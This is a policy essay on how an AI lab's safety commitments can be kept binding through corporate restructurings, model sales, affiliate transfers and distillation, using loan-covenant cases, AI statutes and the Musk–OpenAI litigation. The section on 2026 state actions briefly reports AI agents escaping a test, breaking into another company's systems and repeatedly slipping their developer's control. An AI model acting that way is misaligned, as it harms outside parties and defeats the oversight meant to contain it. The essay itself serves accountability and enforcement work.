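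An AI lab wouldn't even need to go slowly, because the usual test measures the value of assets and not their danger. Suppose Northlab has $10 billion of assets: $8 billion of computers, $1.6 billion of cash and the weights of its High model, which it values at the $400 million they cost to train. If it sells only the weights, it transfers:

$400 million ÷ $10 billion = 4% of its assets

A court could give some weight to the model's importance to the business, but 4% is a long way from "substantially all". Northlab's clause should apply to any transfer of a covered model, however small its share of the balance sheet:

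> Northlab may not sell, license or otherwise transfer a covered model until the recipient has signed this commitment and given the trustees the same rights they have at Northlab. The same applies to any company that pays Northlab and hires a fifth or more of Northlab's research staff within a year. Transfers to related recipients count together, whether or not Northlab planned them together.

The recipient has to sign before the transfer because an agreement between Northlab and the trustees cannot bind an outsider. A bondholder can demand repayment if the borrower breaks the rule, but the trustees have no loan to call in. They would be left suing Northlab after it had transferred the model.

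The sentence about staff addresses deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. It applies only when the hiring company also pays Northlab, because Northlab decides whether to accept the payment. It can't stop researchers from resigning and joining a competitor, and California law voids most agreements that would stop them. A buyer could also stay under the threshold by hiring 19% of the staff.

The clause needs an exception for cloud companies that store the weights but cannot use or alter them. Otherwise, Northlab would need a new signatory every time it rented a server. Lenders, however, should sign before they accept the weights as collateral, because they can seize and sell them if Northlab defaults.

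### Affiliate clauses and the J.Crew case

J.Crew, a US clothing retailer, had pledged its brand as collateral to its senior lenders. Its loan contract let it create "unrestricted subsidiaries", which J.Crew controlled but which did not have to follow the lenders' rules. Any asset that J.Crew validly moved into one stopped being collateral for the loan, and the subsidiary could borrow against it.

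The contract limited how much J.Crew could invest in such companies. In December 2016, J.Crew combined several allowances with an exception that lawyers now call the "trapdoor", which let one type of subsidiary pass on what it had received. According to IHS's *Does that J. Crew loan covenant only come in an extra-small?*, J.Crew moved more than 70% of its trademark assets to a new Cayman subsidiary while it had over $2 billion of debt. In 2017, it exchanged new notes backed by the brand for older unsecured notes that were coming due.

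The holders of those unsecured notes had ranked behind the senior lenders, but now had the first claim on the brand. J.Crew controlled the brand throughout. It only had to move the brand to a company that the contract did not bind. Northlab could do the same by giving its High model to Newlab.

### How lenders responded to J.Crew

Lenders began adding "J.Crew blockers", clauses that forbid a borrower from moving important intellectual property into an unrestricted subsidiary. *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* (Buccola and Nini, 2024) measures how quickly they did so, using 664 US loan contracts signed between January 2016 and June 2022.

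Researchers found no blockers before the J.Crew deal and very few in the three years after it. S&P Global Ratings found them in only 17% of loans in September 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *Distressed Daily* (2019). Use of blockers rose quickly only after several well-known companies copied J.Crew during the Covid pandemic. By 2022, most new loans that allowed unrestricted subsidiaries had a blocker.

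However, about half of the contracts allowed unrestricted subsidiaries throughout the period, and the amounts that borrowers could move into them did not fall. Buccola and Nini conclude that both sides find this flexibility valuable, for example to finance a fast-growing new business separately. Bargaining power may also be part of the reason. Companies owned by private equity firms, which negotiate loans constantly, were about 29 percentage points less likely to have a contract that ruled out these transfers altogether.

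A blocker may also be too weak to work. Spence, in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers*, graded the wording in European debt issued in 2025. Blockers appeared in 89% of loans and 44% of bonds, but he rated only about 10% of the loan blockers and 4% of the bond blockers as good. The share of all contracts with a good blocker was therefore:

89% × 10% ≈ 9% of loans

44% × 4% ≈ 2% of bonds

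Spence writes for Octus, which sells this kind of analysis to investors, and he graded the text without testing how it performed in disputes. But the weaknesses he lists are specific, and each could appear in an AI safety commitment. The percentages are based only on contracts that had a blocker.

| Weakness | Loans | Bonds | Equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only intellectual property | About 90% | About 90% | Covers weights but not the code and staff needed to rebuild them |
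| Applies only if a transfer has a "material adverse effect" | 21% | 37% | Applies only if a transfer "materially" increases risk |
| Forbids transfers but not reclassifying a subsidiary | 16% | 39% | Lets the lab remove a subsidiary from its framework |
| Leaves some transfer allowances available | 13% | 7% | Leaves an unrelated research exception available |

Envision Healthcare, a US medical company, used the reclassification gap. A borrower using this gap leaves the asset where it is, and its board passes a resolution declaring that the subsidiary holding it is now unrestricted. Northlab could do the same by training a High model in a subsidiary and then publishing a new list of the companies its framework covers, with that subsidiary left out.

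Older loans remain exposed because a new clause usually protects only new contracts. At the end of March 2026, 11.8% of the US loans in a leading index had a high limit on transfers, simple majority voting and no blocker, according to CreditSights' *Lens on Loopholes* (2026).

Borrowers have also found ways around the blockers. *State of the Market* (Feng, 2026) describes how Xerox moved assets into a joint venture in February 2026. Xerox's loan contract had a J.Crew blocker, but it defined a subsidiary as a company in which Xerox's group owned more than 50% of the voting shares. The blocker and most of the contract's other limits therefore did not apply to a 50–50 joint venture.

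Feng checked thirteen new draft loan contracts from the following months and found only two with a blocker broad enough to cover a deal like Xerox's. Six defined a subsidiary partly by control, which might help, but two joint venture partners can each claim the other is in control. He considers a blocker that covers all "affiliates" the best existing approach, though it raises the same doubt about control.

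Northlab can reduce that doubt by specifying what counts as control and by making access to the model a separate trigger:

> This commitment binds Northlab and every company it controls. Northlab controls a company if it holds half or more of the votes, can appoint half or more of the directors, or can decide how the company uses a covered model. Northlab may not remove a company from this commitment while that company trains, holds or serves a covered model. Northlab may not give any other affiliate, partner or joint venture access to the weights of a covered model until that company has signed this commitment.

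The clause works better for Northlab's subsidiaries than for its parent or sister companies, because Northlab can order only its subsidiaries to follow the commitment. If the founder sells Northlab to a larger group in a triangular merger, the clause still binds Northlab, but the buyer can train its next High model at another of its companies. To prevent this, the shareholders would have to promise not to sell control unless the buyer signs the commitment. They should make that promise before there is a buyer, and without an exception for friendly owners like the "permitted holders" in xAI's debt terms.

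### Exceptions and the Serta ruling

A commitment needs exceptions for activities such as safety testing, and a company can try to fit a forbidden deal into one of them. Serta Simmons, an American mattress maker, did this with an exception in its loan agreement in June 2020.

Serta's loan contract required it to treat lenders in the same class alike, except that it could buy back loans from individual lenders through an "open market purchase". Serta privately negotiated with a bare majority of its lenders, who voted to allow new debt that ranked ahead of the other lenders' loans. In return, the majority could exchange their old loans for $875 million of the new debt, and they lent another $200 million. Serta called the exchange an open market purchase.

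A bankruptcy judge accepted this reading in June 2023. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that decision on 31 December 2024. It held that an open market purchase means buying on the market where investors trade such loans, at the price available there, so a private deal with chosen lenders didn't qualify. Under Serta's reading, the exception would have covered almost any negotiated purchase, leaving the rule with little effect.

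On the same day, a New York appeals court allowed a similar deal by Mitel, a telecommunications company. Mitel's contract let it "purchase" loans and did not mention an open market. Drafters should therefore not expect judges to narrow a broad exception.

The excluded lenders won their argument four and a half years after the deal, when Serta had already been through bankruptcy. New loan contracts changed much sooner. Buccola and Nini found that the share of new loans with terms blocking such deals rose from about 40% before Serta's deal to 75% a year later and more than 85% by mid-2022. Most of the new protection came from one added line requiring every affected lender's consent before new debt could rank ahead of old debt.

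Northlab's version could be:

> An exception permits only what it expressly describes, and only for its stated purpose. If its meaning is unclear, the safeguards apply until the outside reviewer decides. Nobody may offer a trustee any payment or other benefit in return for consent.

The last sentence addresses Serta's tactic of winning a majority by offering the lenders who voted yes something the others could not have. It does not cover subtler pressure, such as a threat to stop funding the trustees' staff. The rule on unclear exceptions will also sometimes delay harmless work, including safety research the drafters forgot to mention.

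### General anti-avoidance clauses in AI laws

California came close to enacting a general anti-avoidance clause for AI companies. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable if two conditions were met:

- In developing their corporate structure, the companies had taken steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
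- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or a court order against the developer.

The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to customers in return for access to its products. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025).

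The clause would have gone further than the ordinary rules on piercing the corporate veil, because it specified when judges had to look past the separate companies. But it required proof of both purpose and effect. It also focused on how companies developed their structure, so it might have missed a transfer to a subsidiary created years earlier for an honest reason. It would have made affiliates liable for a violation without directly requiring them to test their models or keep safeguards running.

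New York's amended RAISE Act addresses transfers through disclosure. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large frontier developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company and its main owners. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the information materially changes. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 has no such requirement.

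The filing would tell New York that a model had a new owner, but it has several gaps:

- The act does not require advance notice of a transfer or let the state refuse one.
- An exclusive license might give another company full use of a model without transferring ownership.
- Like California's law, the act puts its main duties on companies that train frontier models, so a company that only buys one may not have to publish a framework.
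- The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, though the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

The penalty for operating without a statement applies to "any person", which might include a buyer. But another section preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or entity was responsible for the harm. After a split, the company that trained the model and the company that released it could each blame the other. SB 1047's joint liability would have made that argument much less useful.

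New York's financial regulator can write further rules under the act, including new reporting requirements, so it could require notice before a transfer. But it would probably need new legislation to make the buyer adopt the seller's framework.

A private commitment can do what neither text does and make the duty itself follow the model. Northlab's general clause uses an effect test for the duty and leaves purpose for the penalties:

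> If Northlab or its affiliates take any step, or series of steps, that lets someone use a covered model without the listed safeguards, this commitment applies as if Northlab had given that access directly. The trustees do not have to prove why Northlab took those steps. Proof of intent to avoid this commitment can increase the penalty.

The wording covers only steps by Northlab's own group, so Northlab would not be in breach if a foreign government stole the weights despite good security. It also avoids the phrase "bona fide", which some loan drafters use to separate real deals from evasions. Feng points out that contracts rarely define the phrase, so in practice the borrower often decides whether its own deal is bona fide.

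The clause still works only if someone applies it. Northlab can discourage a reviewer from taking the UK panel's approach by adding that the general clause applies even where a specific clause does not.

### A clause tied to the weights

The other clauses bind companies, but a clause tied to the weights is meant to bind whoever has the model, including a company that buys it three sales later and has never dealt with Northlab.

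Land law has had a rule like this since *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848). Charles Tulk sold the garden in London's Leicester Square to a buyer who promised to keep it open. After several more sales, Edward Moxhay bought it and wanted to build on it. He had never made the promise himself, but the court stopped him because he had known about it when he bought the land.

This precedent has two limits for AI. English courts use the rule to enforce restrictions, such as a ban on building, but not duties to spend money or do work. A ban on releasing a model without safeguards resembles a restriction, but a requirement to test the model every six months resembles a duty to do work. Courts have also been reluctant to apply the rule to movable goods, and how they would treat a computer file is uncertain.

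Software licenses are a closer model. Many open-source licenses let anyone copy and change a program on condition that they pass on the same terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had used open-source model railroad software without following its license. A US appeals court held that breaking a license condition can infringe copyright, so the owner was not limited to a contract claim and could seek an order to stop the copying. AI developers have adopted the method. The license for BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, bans certain uses and requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the bans.

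The method is strongest if the developer owns a copyright in the weights, but whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, because a training process produces them rather than a human author. Without copyright, the license is mainly a contract and might not bind someone who obtained the weights without agreeing to it. Trade secret law can help until the weights become public.

The clause also has to define how much a model can change before it counts as a new one. SB 1047 covered unmodified copies, fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The original RAISE Act went further by including some models made through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Cooley reports that New York removed distillation from the definition in the 2026 amendments. Northlab should include it, because Newlab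 could otherwise reproduce most of a High model's abilities without ever copying its weights:

> Anyone who receives a covered model may use it only with the listed safeguards, and may pass it on only to someone who accepts these terms. The same applies to a copy, a modified version, or a model trained largely on its outputs. A modified version stops being covered only when the outside reviewer finds that it does not have High capability.

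The word "largely" will cause disputes, because developers train on data from many sources and the internet now contains a lot of AI-written text. A percentage would be clearer but nearly impossible for outsiders to measure. The reviewer's capability test is more useful because it depends on whether the new model is dangerous rather than how much it derives from the old one.

### Northlab's full clause set against the exits

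The clauses belong in different documents. The merger wording should be in the charter, because it governs what shareholders can approve. The successor, affiliate, exception and general clauses should be in a contract with the trustees, who can then sue if Northlab breaks them. The charter should bar Northlab from changing or ending that contract without the trustees' consent. The weights clause should be in every license, so that each new user agrees to it directly.

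In the table, "blocked" means that the exit would need the trustees' consent or would breach a clause. A company could still take a blocked exit without anyone noticing in time.

| Exit | Clause that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convert or merge into a company with a new charter | Merger wording | Blocked |
| Reincorporate without the trustees' veto | Merger wording | Blocked |
| Split under Texas law and leave the promise behind | Merger wording, successor | Blocked |
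| Sell the High model alone | Successor | Blocked |
| Transfer the model to Newlab or a 50–50 joint venture | Affiliate | Blocked |
| Drop a subsidiary from the framework | Affiliate | Blocked while it handles a covered model |
| License the model and let the staff leave | Successor, weights | License blocked; staff can still leave |
| Sell Northlab to a larger group | Affiliate, shareholders' promise | Partly blocked; depends on the buyer signing |
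| Call a release a preview or a test | Exceptions, outside reviewer | Partly blocked; depends on the reviewer |
| Train and use the model abroad | Northlab's basic promise, which has no geographical limit | Blocked, but harder to enforce |
| Distill the model into a new one | Weights | Partly blocked; hard to prove |
| Sell the weights in bankruptcy | Successor, weights | Partly blocked; a court may override the terms |
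| Start a new lab from scratch | None | Gets through |
| Persuade the trustees to consent | None, unless someone offers them a benefit | Gets through |

The clauses work best when Northlab has to transfer something it owns, and are much weaker against people who leave with only their knowledge. If the founder raises money for a new lab, hires researchers one at a time and trains a model from scratch, the new lab is not a successor to Northlab and has not received a covered model.

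Northlab could ask the founder to promise personally that any frontier lab the founder controls will adopt the same commitment. The promise would have to cover only safeguards, since a promise not to compete might be void in California. It would not bind the founder's former colleagues.

Bankruptcy poses a different problem because a US bankruptcy court can let a company abandon burdensome contracts and sometimes sell its assets free of other people's claims. The trustees would have a better chance if an independent foundation owned the weights and only licensed them to Northlab, because a bankrupt company can generally sell only what it owns. Lenders would then have less collateral, so Northlab might have to pay more to borrow.

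Buyers and investors will also object to some of these clauses. A large company may refuse to put all of its AI work under another lab's trustees just to acquire one model. Northlab could make this easier to accept by letting the buyer switch to its own safeguards once the outside reviewer has approved them, but this relies on the reviewer not to approve weaker ones.

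## Detecting an exit and getting it stopped

Northlab's clauses work only if someone enforces them. That person has to learn of the change, have standing (the legal right to bring the case), sue before the time limit expires and win a remedy that still makes a difference. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI got past the standing requirement but failed because he filed it too late.

### Musk's right to sue OpenAI

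Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court, and Microsoft later became a defendant. Breach of charitable trust, the eighteenth claim in Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), became the center of the case. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source.

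OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject the claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that no charitable trust existed. In its view, he had made an ordinary gift for OpenAI's general purposes. He had also given much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsors legally own whatever donors put in.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in January 2026. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces how California widened the right to sue. Until 1964, only the state attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, the state's supreme court also allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in a trust, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. In 2005, an appeals court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship the donor had funded. Gonzalez Rogers held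 that Musk had a similar interest, and that giving through an intermediary did not remove it.

OpenAI also argued that a California charity statute could not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. The judge rejected this because OpenAI had its assets, its main office and most of its activities in California. On this reasoning, a charity cannot escape California's rules on who may sue just by incorporating elsewhere.

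The ruling helps donors who attach conditions to their gifts, though they would be safer putting those conditions in a signed document. It does not help ordinary users or worried members of the public, whom California courts have deliberately kept from bringing such suits to protect charities from harassment. It is also one federal trial judge's reading of state law, which other courts need not follow.

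### What Musk knew and when

The case revealed facts that no outside monitor could have found. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the subsidiary. OpenAI had announced the subsidiary, and Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the scale of the transfer or the details of the profit cap, which an OpenAI witness put at "north of $250 billion".

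Others had suspicions earlier. In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. In November 2017, Brockman had written in his private files that he could not say he and his colleagues were committed to the nonprofit. If they said so and became a for-profit benefit corporation three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". Musk obtained these documents only by suing.

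### The trial and the verdict

Musk first sought a preliminary injunction to halt OpenAI's restructuring until trial. In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused it but offered an early trial. Fortune (2025) reported that she seemed inclined to block the conversion if Musk could prove that a charitable trust existed. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, six months before the trial began.

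The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. The nine jurors had only an advisory role, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected their finding. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, they unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft.

The jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so nobody has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI breached it. The verdict arrived about an hour into the hearing on remedies. Musk's first expert had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk wanted damages paid to charity, Altman removed from OpenAI's board and the for-profit structure undone.

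Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). He will have difficulty winning because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

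OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the decision was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Time limits exist partly to prevent this, and also to spare defendants from answering for events that witnesses no longer remember. Musk had founded xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, in 2023, so he was a poor representative of the public interest, even if his claim was sound.

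### Why gradual change makes the deadline hard to fix

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. The period began when he discovered the breach or should have discovered it, so he needed a starting date no earlier than August 2021. OpenAI changed in stages over a decade, and each stage offers a different possible starting date.

| Event | Date | Would a suit in August 2024 be in time? |
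|---|---|---|
| Musk suspects he is "being swindled" and stops his quarterly gifts | 2017 | No |
| OpenAI creates the for-profit and moves its staff and technology | March 2019 | No, 29 months late |
| Musk writes that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI | September 2020 | No, 11 months late |
| Microsoft invests another $2 billion | March 2021 | No, 5 months late |
| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | January 2023 | Yes, with 17 months left |
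| OpenAI completes its restructuring | October 2025 | The suit came first |

OpenAI relied on the 2017 and 2019 events. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until the 2023 investment. Microsoft could redeem that stake for up to $60 billion at first, but the limit would grow by 20% a year from 2025. After four increases it would be:

$60 billion × 1.2⁴ ≈ $124 billion

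A cap that doubles in four years limits profit much less than a fixed one, which partly supports Musk's view that 2023 was different. But he had publicly complained about Microsoft's influence in 2020, and the jury concluded he had waited too long.

An early lawsuit against a gradual change can look premature. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the business and would receive everything above the caps. A company that moves slowly can therefore argue for several years that any suit is premature, and after that argue that it was filed too late.

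Northlab's trustees can avoid much of this by contract. Delaware allows parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 to set their own time limit for suing, up to 20 years. The contract should start the period for each step when the trustees receive written notice of that step. Northlab could also sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while the two sides negotiate. These terms would expose Northlab to old claims for longer, but it could start the period at any time by telling the trustees in writing what it had done.

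### What an attorney general can do about a charity

An attorney general can defend a charity's assets without having donated to it. California's attorney general can also do this for out-of-state nonprofits that operate in the state. In a petition asking the state to act against OpenAI, the San Francisco Foundation cited a court ruling that the attorney general is "authorized and required" to keep such assets devoted to their charitable purpose.

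California also gives its attorney general ten years to bring most cases of this kind. If the period for challenging OpenAI's 2019 transfer began that March, Musk's three years to sue ended in March 2022, but the attorney general would have until March 2029. In the memorandum it signed with OpenAI, California gave up its objection to the 2025 restructuring but reserved its other rights.

Nobody can easily force an attorney general to use this route. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of California nonprofits, has asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit the memorandum before OpenAI sells shares to the public, the Economic Security Project announced. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that the coalition also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras over executives' ties to that company. Bonta can decline both requests.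 He can also grant relator status, which lets a private person sue in the state's name, but he decides who receives it.

### The state actions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Fifteen state attorneys general soon ordered OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company for information around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

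Delaware followed with its own investigative subpoena. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported it on 2 November, a year after the state had cleared the restructuring. A subpoena is a way to find out what happened and does not mean that Delaware has found a violation.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants still to be identified. The introduction calls them all "OpenAI" and accuses them together. The state probably named both organizations because the PBC runs the business, while the Foundation controls the PBC and houses the safety committee. With both in court, neither can blame the other in its absence, and a judge can give orders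 to both.

The state chose two legal grounds that apply to any business:

- **Unfair competition.** California's law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments, and broke "its own internal policies".
- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

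The complaint's caption does not cite charity law or SB 53, and its introduction does not mention the 2025 memorandum. California could have brought the same two claims against a developer that had never had a nonprofit parent or made any promises to a state.

The deception claim is the more useful of the two for someone drafting a commitment. It could make a voluntary safety policy enforceable if a company tells customers it follows the policy and then doesn't. But a company can reduce the risk of such a claim by promising less in public. The claim also works poorly against exits, because a company that has moved a model to an affiliate may be able to say truthfully that it kept its own policy.

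Liability under nuisance law depends on a company's conduct, not its promises, so rewording a framework is no defense. It is uncertain how courts will apply nuisance law to AI testing. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to extend it to the marketing of opioids.

The dispute over information may matter as much as either claim. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If an attorney general with subpoena powers has as much trouble getting information as California alleges, trustees with only a right to "reasonable information" should expect to have more.

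### Naming every company in the group

States have dealt with OpenAI's many companies in different ways. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names five OpenAI organizations and Altman personally.

In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that lists six names. Two of them, the Foundation and OpenAI, Inc., are the new and old names of the same organization. The list omits OpenAI Group PBC, the company at the center of the business since 2025. This probably does no harm, because the definition also includes the "parent companies, subsidiaries, and corporate affiliates" of everyone named. A drafter should use both a list, which makes it clear who is bound today, and general wording, which covers companies that the drafter missed or that do not exist yet.

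Alabama also identified an OpenAI blog post "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026", according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. OpenAI therefore cannot change what the subpoena covers by editing the page. A contract that refers to a company's online safety framework should likewise specify the version by date and attach a copy.

### Other people who can act

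| Route | Who can use it | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with trustees | The trustees | An order stopping a deal | Trustees may lack money or information |
| Shareholder suit over a PBC's purpose | Holders of enough stock | An order to directors | Directors have wide discretion |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general alone | Up to $1 million per violation | Depends largely on what the company promised |
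| Whistleblowing | Employees | Early information | An exit may break no law |
| Public criticism | Anyone | Pressure and evidence | No power to compel |

Delaware's $2 million threshold for suing a PBC's directors over the public benefit applies only to listed companies. In a private one, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the stock. OpenAI is still private, so at its $852 billion valuation in June the threshold would have been:

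2% × $852 billion ≈ $17 billion

Anthropic is listed, and at its offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough to bring this kind of suit. A small investment fund could afford that. Listing therefore makes a suit much easier to start, but no easier to win. Directors are generally safe if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could make. People who merely benefit from the company's public purpose cannot sue.

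SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lawyer drafting the transfer, an accountant setting up the new company or an engineer copying the weights may be the first to see an exit, and they may not be covered. The transfer might also be legal, which would leave them no violation to report. Northlab should promise not to punish any worker or contractor for telling the trustees about a planned transfer.

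Alabama has asked OpenAI for the names of people who raised safety concerns. The request could lead investigators to the best witnesses, but it could also discourage reports from employees who expected to stay anonymous.

Outside watchdogs can investigate without anyone's permission. The Midas Project found the issue behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by comparing OpenAI's framework with the model's system card, and another nonprofit found in state records that xAI had lost its PBC status. Neither group could compel the company it investigated to act, but both gave reporters and state officials something specific to ask about.

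### Twenty-one days against a court's timetable

Suppose Northlab, which has promised 21 days' notice, signs a deal on day 0 to transfer its High model to Newlab. The trustees need two weeks to understand the deal, then ask a court for a preliminary injunction. Elon Musk asked for one against OpenAI on 29 November 2024 and got a ruling on 4 March 2025, 95 days later.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Northlab signs the deal and sends a complete notice |
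| 14 | The trustees ask for a preliminary injunction |
| 20 | Last full day to obtain an emergency order |
| 21 | Northlab can complete the transfer if no order stops it |
| 35 to 42 | Hearing on the injunction, if a judge made an emergency order on day 20 |
| 109 | Ruling, at the pace of Musk's request |

Without an emergency order, the trustees would get their ruling 88 days after Newlab received the model:

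14 + 95 − 21 = 88 days

Courts can move faster. In California, a judge who grants a temporary restraining order before hearing from the other side must normally hold a hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped the Hershey sale within weeks of going to court. But the trustees would have to show quickly that they were likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm. A private party usually must also post a bond to cover the company's losses if the order proves wrong, and the trustees might not be able to afford the bond for delaying a multibillion-dollar deal.

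US merger law has a better design. Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal antitrust agencies and normally wait 30 days. If an agency asks for more information, the waiting period continues until after the companies have supplied it. The companies bear the cost of delay, so they have a reason to answer. Northlab could adopt a similar rule:

> Northlab must give the trustees 60 days' written notice before it completes any transaction covered by this commitment. If the trustees object within that time, nobody may move a covered model until a court has ruled on their request for a preliminary injunction. The trustees do not have to post a bond.

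A judge may still insist on a bond despite the clause's last sentence. The clause also lets the trustees delay a harmless deal, and a lender or buyer may withdraw while waiting. Northlab could limit the delay by requiring the trustees to go to court within ten days of objecting.

A narrower order may be enough. It could let Northlab complete the financial side of the deal while an independent party held the encryption keys to the model, so that Newlab owned the weights but could not use them. If the trustees won, the court could order the keys returned. If Newlab had already published the weights, the court could do little more than award damages or order Newlab to stop serving the model.

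### What a monitor should watch

Public records can reveal a change, but usually too late to prevent it. A charter amendment, for example, normally takes effect when the company files it with the state. Transfers of model weights may leave no public record. A monitor therefore needs both public sources and a contractual right to see internal records.

| What to watch | Where to look | Warning sign | What it can miss |
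|---|---|---|---|
| Charter filings | State business registers | A conversion, division or new class of shares | Private trust and shareholder agreements |
| Subsidiary lists | Annual reports and terms of service | A new company supplying or training models | Small subsidiaries |
| Definitions | Dated copies of the safety framework | A narrower "deploy" or a missing affiliate | Interpretations the company has not published |
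| Weights | Access logs, encryption keys and licenses | A full copy under another company's control | Copies made outside the logged systems |
| Staff | Payroll records for each company | Researchers moving together to an affiliate | Contractors and informal help |

Listed US companies can leave subsidiaries off the list in their annual reports if those subsidiaries, taken together, fall below size tests generally set at 10% of the group's assets or income. This gap is particularly useful to an AI lab. In the earlier example, Northlab's High model made up 4% of its assets, so a new subsidiary that held only the model and had no income yet might never appear on the list.

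The monitor also has to look often enough. If Northlab had to post its 21-day notices on a web page without telling anyone, a monitor who checked every 91 days would have only this chance of seeing a particular notice in time:

21 ÷ 91 ≈ 23%

A weekly check would find every notice with at least 14 days left, and software can do most of the checking by comparing each page with its last saved copy. A large group makes many harmless changes, so the monitor should first ask whether a change affects who can use a covered model or which safeguards apply to it.

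Once a monitor has noticed a suspicious step, or should have noticed it, the company can argue that the time limit for suing has started. The trustees should record what they knew and when, object in writing to each step, and, if they decide to wait, ask the company for a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit. If the company refuses, they may have to sue while the change still looks small.
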